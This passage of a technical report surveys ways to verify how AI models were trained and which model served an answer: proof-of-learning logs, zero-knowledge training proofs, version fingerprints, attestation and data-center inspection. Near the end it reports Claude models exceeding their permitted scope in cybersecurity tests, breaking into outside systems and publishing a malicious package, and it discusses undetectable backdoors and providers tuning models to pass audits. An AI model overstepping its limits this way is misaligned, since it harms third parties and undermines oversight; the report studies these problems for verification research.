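Some schemes make each part of training depend on what came before. *PoLO* (2025) divides training into stages and puts a watermark, a hidden pattern, into the weights at each stage. Each watermark depends on the checkpoint the trainer committed to at the end of the previous stage, and the verifier reconstructs the watermark from that checkpoint. An impostor with only the finished weights would lack the earlier checkpoints. Su and colleagues object that watermarks in general don't show that a trainer followed the promised procedure, because the trainer could skip some of the work and still preserve the watermark.

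*SEDULity* (2025) adapts proof-of-learning to a blockchain whose participants earn rewards by training models. The random training seed depends on the previous block and the participant's identity, so a stolen model doesn't match the thief's seed. According to *SEDULity*, forging a valid log is therefore at least as hard as training honestly. A similar claim by Jia and colleagues in 2021 held for only a few months.

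### What the log can tell a user

Researchers are still proposing replacements, including *SciCheck*, a framework published in November 2026. The fixed-tolerance check of 2021 is broken. The later schemes described here have resisted the attacks their developers tried, but none has settled the questions that Fang and colleagues raised about repeating training within a tolerance. A log that passes is therefore useful evidence that the trainer didn't take obvious shortcuts. It is weaker evidence of honest training if the trainer knows the verification rule and has a lot to gain, especially if the verifier didn't supply the data.

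Even a perfect training log covers only how the weights were made. It doesn't include customers' prompts or the answers they received, so a provider could hold a valid log for one model and reply with another. The user also needs separate evidence, such as an attestation or a proof, that the answer came from the logged weights. The final checkpoint's hash can link the log to this evidence. In *OVIG*, the company commits to such a hash after training, and a server could later attest that it loaded weights with that hash.

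The link breaks if the host changes the weights afterward. A 4-bit copy of the final checkpoint has a different hash, even if the host made it exactly as promised. The verifier would also need to repeat the conversion from the logged weights and check that the result matches the file the server loaded.

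## Zero-knowledge proofs and other records of training

Checking a log by repeating parts of the training exposes the data to the verifier and requires it to accept small differences, which a cheating developer can exploit. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid both problems. The developer would commit to the data and the final weights, then prove that training on that data produced those weights. Garg, Goel and colleagues did this for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). For language models, the proofs of training reported so far cover only a limited way of adapting an existing model, or a property of the finished one.

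### Why training is harder to prove than inference

A model answers with fixed weights, but each training step changes the weights used in the next. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as long-running, stateful and often randomized. A proof of the whole run must cover every step and show that each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. Even the small ResNet-20 run in the 2021 proof-of-learning experiments had 78,000 steps.

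Each training step also takes more computation than running the model. After the forward pass, a backward pass calculates the gradient by working from the error back to the input, and then the program updates the weights. The proof has to account for all the intermediate values. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, even when the step changes only a small set of added weights. An 80 GB GPU can do it only by handling one layer at a time.

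The developer also has to prove that each batch came from the committed data, in an order it didn't choose to suit itself. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system in which a public source of random numbers sets the order.

Rounding does more damage in training than in inference because weight updates are tiny. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.002 and the learning rate is 0.01, so the weight should change by 0.00002. If the proof stores numbers in units of 1/4,096, the change is 0.08 units, which rounds to zero, and the weight stays the same. In units of 1/32,768, the change is 0.66 units, which rounds to 1. But finer units need larger lookup tables. To prove a training step on one image for MobileNet v2, an image-recognition model with 3.5 million weights, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed 47.5 seconds with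 the coarser units and 328.3 seconds with the finer ones.

### From small networks to one step of a language model

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a proof system that covers a neural network's entire training run. After each batch, the developer commits to the new weights and produces a proof that covers this step and all the earlier ones. The proof stays the same size however long the run lasts.

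Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove training on each batch of 16 images for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a single pass over the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would take about 48 days. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that Kaizen leaves out softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, which most classifiers and language models use in training.

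ZKAudit includes softmax and produces proofs of only 9 kilobytes. Its developers did not prove a whole training run. They trained models in whole-number arithmetic and estimated that proving a run would cost as little as $282 for a model whose accuracy was within 1 percentage point of ordinary training.

Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, is easier to prove. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains only small matrices added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of a LoRA step for models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues, who include one of zkLoRA's developers, report that a proof takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 1,000 steps would take 69 hours.

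*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that merges the proofs of all LoRA steps into a single file of 4 to 6 MB and takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of an advance this is.

### Proving a result instead of the run

A proof that covers every training step takes more computation as the training run gets longer. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its data. That works for simple models, but nobody knows the best possible weights of a large language model.

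*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, proves how well a finished language model predicts text. It measures this by the loss, the average surprisal of the tokens, which is lower when the predictions are better. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then proves the loss on those texts without revealing the weights.

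If a company says it has adapted a model to biomedical text, an auditor could require the model's loss on such text to be below a threshold. In research that *zkLLMPoT* cites, this kind of training cut the loss from 1.32 to 0.99, so the threshold could be set between those values. An auditor could also check whether the developer trained on a particular document, because an unusually low loss on that document suggests that it did.

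The proof needs only one forward pass, so the computation required doesn't depend on the length of the training. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. These are sums of times for separate operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. The result also doesn't show how the developer got the weights, so a company that copied someone else's biomedical model would pass the same test.

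| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023, as measured in *zkLLMPoT* | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The whole run | 10 minutes, plus 62 minutes to commit | 350 MB |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | The whole run up to the latest batch | 22 minutes per batch of 16 images | 1.36 MB |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | One training step | Up to 328 s per image | 9 KB |
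| zkLoRA, 2025 | 3 to 13 billion weights, most of them fixed | One LoRA step | 122 to 249 s | – |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | Not reported | A whole LoRA run | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | 4 to 6 MB |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | The finished model's loss on chosen texts | 41 to 59 s, added up from separate operations | 17 to 20 MiB |

### Looking for traces of the data

An auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights can check a training record with much less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents one such method, called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over the data, the code and the saved checkpoints, much as in proof-of-learning. The auditor repeats only a few suspicious stretches of training and checks the rest with statistics.

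The statistics rely on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on:

memorization = average loss on text outside the training data − loss on the training text.

Suppose the loss on both is 3.2 before the model trains on a batch. Training might lower the loss on the batch to 3.0, raising its memorization from 0 to 0.2. If the record places the batch between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the rise should appear at the fifth. It then fades over later checkpoints.

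Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and found the rise where it should be according to the record. The rise was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough, and would add about 1.3 percent to the original run's computation.

The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data would change the order completely. The requirement is meant to stop a developer from altering examples to fit a false record, as in the 2021 attacks on proof-of-learning.

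The researchers tried several kinds of false record on GPT-2 and discussed others:

| What the developer does | Does the method catch it? |
|---|---|
| Joins the checkpoints of two separate runs | Yes. The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| Hides the jump with averages of two checkpoints | Yes. The invented checkpoints show no memorization of their supposed data |
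| Skips part of the data it claims to have used | Usually. The test estimates the largest share it could have skipped, and repeating the stretch can confirm it |
| Trains on extra, undisclosed data | Only if the auditor repeats an affected stretch. The memorization test can't look for texts it doesn't have |
| Adds a little data in a few places, or makes small changes to the weights | No, so a hidden backdoor or a copyrighted book could go unnoticed |

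Choi and colleagues call these tests heuristic, not provably secure. The tests also don't cover reinforcement learning, which is a large gap because developers now use it to improve most leading models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can fix the order of that data in advance.

### Repeating the run exactly

Another approach is to repeat all the training and get exactly the same weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates in 64 bits and rounds every intermediate result to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from different chips differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

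Rounding fails when a value lies near a rounding boundary. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the developer's chip gives 2.4999 while the auditor's gives 2.5001. The developer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the developer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But recording a direction for every value would cause new errors. If the developer had 2.0001 and recorded "down", an auditor with 1.9999 would round down to 1 instead of 2. The developer therefore records a direction only when the value is far enough from a whole number.

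If training can be reproduced exactly, the two sides can compare short hashes of their checkpoints instead of the weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, much as the referee in *Verde* repeats one operation.

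The results matched exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and GPT-2 with 117 million. Unlike the fixed-tolerance check of 2021, exact matching permits no error in which a developer could hide false steps. However, the auditor needs the data and enough computing power for the whole run. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government checking every developer this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

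### A forecast for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for verifying the largest training runs. It estimates that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Nobody has built the system.

In their design, the developer would first publish a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. At every step, its GPUs would hash six intermediate results per layer. A device under the auditor's control would hash the traffic between servers, to stop the developer from inventing records of a run that never took place. The auditor could then pick a step. The developer would repeat it from saved weights and prove, for a random sample of the results, that the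 calculation was correct.

The proof would check the GPU's floating-point results directly, so the developer wouldn't need an integer substitute. Freivalds's test doesn't work on these results because rounding makes a correct product fail. The auditor would instead check a sample of 4,605 entries per matrix product. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the sample would miss all of them about once in 10²⁰ times.

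The researchers estimate that proving one full training step for a model with 405 billion weights would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours, so an auditor could request only a few such proofs. The estimate of 2 to 10 percent excludes these proofs, which the researchers expect to take a fraction of a percent of the training budget. It mostly reflects the slowdown from making GPUs give identical results every time. That slowdown was 1.6 to 8.2 percent in a test with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs.

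Such a system could enforce a legal limit on computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the models it regulates most strictly. Each proof would include a running total of operations, which would have to stay below the limit the developer committed to.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass. They know of no zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and their first goal is to prove it for a model with just a million weights. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the system. The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centers. Most of the strongest models use at least one of these, so even a prototype that arrived on time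 would not cover those models.

### Connecting a training proof to a service

Like a training log, a training proof helps a customer only if it concerns the same weights that produce the answers. ZKAudit's training proof ends with a published commitment to the final weights. When someone later asks a question about the model, the developer computes the answer and proves it correct, and that proof also hashes the weights. If the developer had used different weights, the hash wouldn't match the commitment.

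Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a system that recommends films. A user who suspected the operator of hiding a film could ask how high the committed model ranked it. Estimating the film's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59.

That recommender is tiny compared with a language model. To do the same for a chat service, the developer would need a training proof and an inference proof that use the same commitment.

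## What a valid check leaves unproved

A zero-knowledge proof from a flawless proof system shows a user that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular prompt. It doesn't show whether those are the weights the company advertised, whether the answer is true, or what the company sent to its other customers.

### Who vouches for the commitment

A commitment does not include a product name or test result, so someone has to state which model it belongs to. Anyone can check that statement against the published files if the weights are open, but only the developer and auditors with access can check it if the weights are closed.

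A provider that chooses the statement to be proved can commit to any weights, including untrained ones. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a paper on such proofs, concerns committed weights that take hardly any computation to run. So a proof alone isn't evidence that a large or capable model ran.

The insurer's customers are better off because an auditor has examined the insurer's model and can publish the commitment with the audit report. The auditor also has to test the version that the proofs cover, which may be an integer approximation of the model.

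### When the tested model changes

Evaluators usually publish their results under a model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if that name still refers to the tested system whenever and wherever people rely on the claim. If an evaluator finds in March that a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, and the provider changes the system in April, a hospital that buys access to the model in May can't rely on that figure, though it may still be correct for the March version.

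If a second team later repeats a test and gets a different result, the first team may have made a mistake, the two teams may have tested differently, or the provider may have changed the system. Nobody can tell which without a way to identify the system each team tested.

Ristea and Mavroudis focus mainly on ordinary maintenance, not fraud, and show how it can obstruct regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok model could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

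They also measured how stable OpenAI's model names are. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six names, using the same settings and account. They recorded each reply's `system_fingerprint`, OpenAI's label for the configuration that produced it.

| Model name | Share of replies with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
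| gpt-4.1 | 7% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 19% | 37 |

Researchers and auditors widely treat dated model names as fixed versions, yet each one returned dozens of fingerprints or more. The survey doesn't show how often the model's behavior changed, because a new fingerprint might reflect only a software update on some servers. Still, the fingerprint field does little to help an auditor confirm that the tested system is still running.

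Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for decisions by regulators, because any change to the attested configuration changes the report. This assumes the provider doesn't control the whole attestation system. For routine monitoring, they recommend testing the answers, which doesn't need the provider's cooperation.

A provider could defeat a test that compares a model's current answers with its earlier ones by tuning a new version to repeat the old answers to the questions it expects. One proposed defense is for auditors to publish some questions, so that others can repeat the check, and keep a second, changing set secret. If answers to the secret questions change while answers to the published ones stay the same, the provider has probably tuned the model to the test.

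### Proving a test score

A developer can also prove that a model got its reported test score. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) proposed this for models with secret weights. Its proof system publishes a hash of the weights, which ties the score to one model.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed, on a range of real models, how a developer can prove a model's test score while keeping its weights private. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, runs the model on public test inputs, proves the outputs and combines the proofs into a statement that the committed weights reach a certain accuracy or fairness score. If a later answer comes with a proof that uses the same commitment, the user knows that the model behind it achieved that score. Two members of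 the team worked at EZKL, which makes software for such proofs.

Proving a model's answers takes a manageable amount of computation for some tests. FlashProve handles requests of up to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for many multiple-choice questions. At the speed Anthropic measured for batches of 24, proving the answers to 1,000 requests of that length would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, and the developer would need to do it only once per model. But many safety tests require long answers that a person or another model has to grade, and a proof of the score would have to cover the grading too.

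The score may also be misleading if the developer trained the model on the public questions. An auditor can guard against this by choosing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, the claim to be proved includes the test texts, the model's design and the scoring formula, so the developer can't change any of them to get a better result.

*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a similar system for banks. A bank and its supervisor agree on thresholds for measures of fair lending, and the bank proves that its model meets them on a dataset it has committed to. The proof doesn't show that the dataset is complete. Suppose one group's approval rate divided by another's must be at least 0.8. If the bank approves 300 of 500 applicants from the first group and 400 of 500 from the second, the ratio is 0.75 and the bank fails. If it omits 100 rejected applicants in the first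 group from the dataset, the ratio rises to 0.94 and the bank can produce a valid proof.

The software also has no convenient way to link a score to the model the bank uses for real loans. It relies on ezkl, which builds the weights into the equations, so only the keys for making and checking the proofs connect a score to particular weights. The design calls for a separate commitment that a supervisor could check, but the current code doesn't have one.

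### A verified model can still misbehave

A proven score describes average results on one test, and a wrong answer can have as valid a proof as a right one.

A model may also contain a backdoor, which changes its behavior when a hidden trigger appears in the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying the classifier. For certain training methods, the backdoor is undetectable even with full access to the weights and training data, and the trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that training followed the promised procedure on the promised data would therefore also have to show where the random numbers came from. ZKAudit does this for the order of the data, which it takes from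 a public source.

Models can also behave badly without anyone having planned it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

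Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, concluding that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. Nobody doubted which models had run, and a proof that the claimed model produced each token would have passed. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and the company says building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

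The same weights can also behave well in one run and badly in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. These runs were part of a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going beyond the permitted scope, an evaluator who tried five runs would see no problem about 31 percent of the time.

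Even so, the investigation depended on knowing which model had run. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the records, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently. It also compared versions in a simulated copy of one incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures help a customer choose between models only if the names still refer to the versions Anthropic tested. In the Grok case, regulators lacked a clear record of which version had caused the harm.

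### Prompts, filters and tools

Kind, who writes a personal blog, lists four things a user might want to confirm about a remote model:

- the provider passed the user's input to the model unchanged
- it used the settings that the user chose
- it ran the model that the user requested
- it returned the model's output unchanged

A proof that covers only the weights doesn't verify the settings, the output or the full input. A fuller proof can cover all three. If the provider keeps part of the input secret, such as a system prompt, it can commit to that text. A customer can then confirm that the hidden prompt is the same today as last week, but not what it contains. The prompt could include an instruction to favor a sponsor's products, and every proof would still pass. To rule that out, an auditor would have to read the prompt and publish its commitment, as with closed weights.

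Safety filters are often separate models. Turning off such a filter doesn't change the main model's weights, so a proof about those weights passes either way. In the tests that led to the Claude incidents, Anthropic had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that it adds to its released models. It later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A user who relies on the filters needs evidence that they ran, such as an attestation that covers the whole service.

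Agents also depend on tools. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant looks up a customer's policy in a database that wrongly lists it as expired. The model refuses the claim, and the proof correctly shows that the audited weights produced the refusal from that record. To detect the error, the customer needs evidence about the database, such as a copy of the policy signed by the insurer.

A proof also doesn't show what the provider did with the prompt afterward. The three hosts that OpenRouter dropped in November 2026 came under suspicion after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller reports that one of the hosts apparently runs models only on attested hardware. Its removal doesn't establish where a leak occurred, but a customer who had confirmed that it ran the right model would still have had reason to worry about the prompt.

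### Serving only approved models

According to Razzaq's summary, one use Anthropic lists for FlashProve is helping regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. A regulator could test a model, record its commitment and then demand proofs for a random sample of the company's answers.

A regulator's spot checks work only if they sample from all the answers the company sends out. Suppose a company logs a million answers from the approved model and sends out another 50,000 from an unapproved one without logging them. The regulator could check every logged answer and find nothing wrong. Customers could help by looking up their own answers in the log. If they looked up one in a thousand at random, they would find about 50 missing. This wouldn't expose answers used by the company's own staff or sold to customers who want the unapproved model.

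The regulator also has to decide which changes require a new approval. A commitment to the weights alone stays the same when the company rewrites the system prompt or removes a filter, while one that covers the whole configuration changes with every small update. If every fingerprint in the two-month OpenAI survey had counted as a new system, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would have needed 163 approvals. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", according to Ristea and Mavroudis, so someone has to judge which updates are substantial. The regulator would also have to approve any fallback model that the company openly uses for some requests.

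Anthropic also lists proofs as one possible part of a toolkit for confirming that hardware is serving inference, which could support rules on the pace of AI development. Proofs alone couldn't confirm this, because a zero-knowledge proof doesn't show which chips did the work. A company could generate proofs for all its answers on one group of servers while training a forbidden model on another.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes several ways to check a whole data center. One is to securely log all of a model's inputs and outputs so that an inspector can later recompute a sample. Another is to measure the chips' power use, which roughly shows what they are doing and reveals less about trade secrets.

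Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND outlined a third proposal, to test the chips' memory. Suppose the approved model takes up 60 GB on a chip with 80 GB. An inspector could fill the other 20 GB with random numbers and ask for them back at unpredictable times. If the chip has to reply before it could fetch the numbers from elsewhere, it must keep them in its own memory, which leaves no room for a second model.

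The workshop summary also warns that attestation alone is probably not enough when a government controls the data center. It adds that current confidential computing is generally impractical for running the largest models at scale because their weights take up several terabytes.

Some systems would be much harder to inspect than data centers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects technical and political barriers to block agreement on some activities, especially detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in weapons. Open weights add to the difficulty because anyone with suitable hardware can run an unapproved model without a provider.

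*Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), says that verification tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. David thinks that governments that agreed now to pause training new models would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted uses, making such an agreement less costly.
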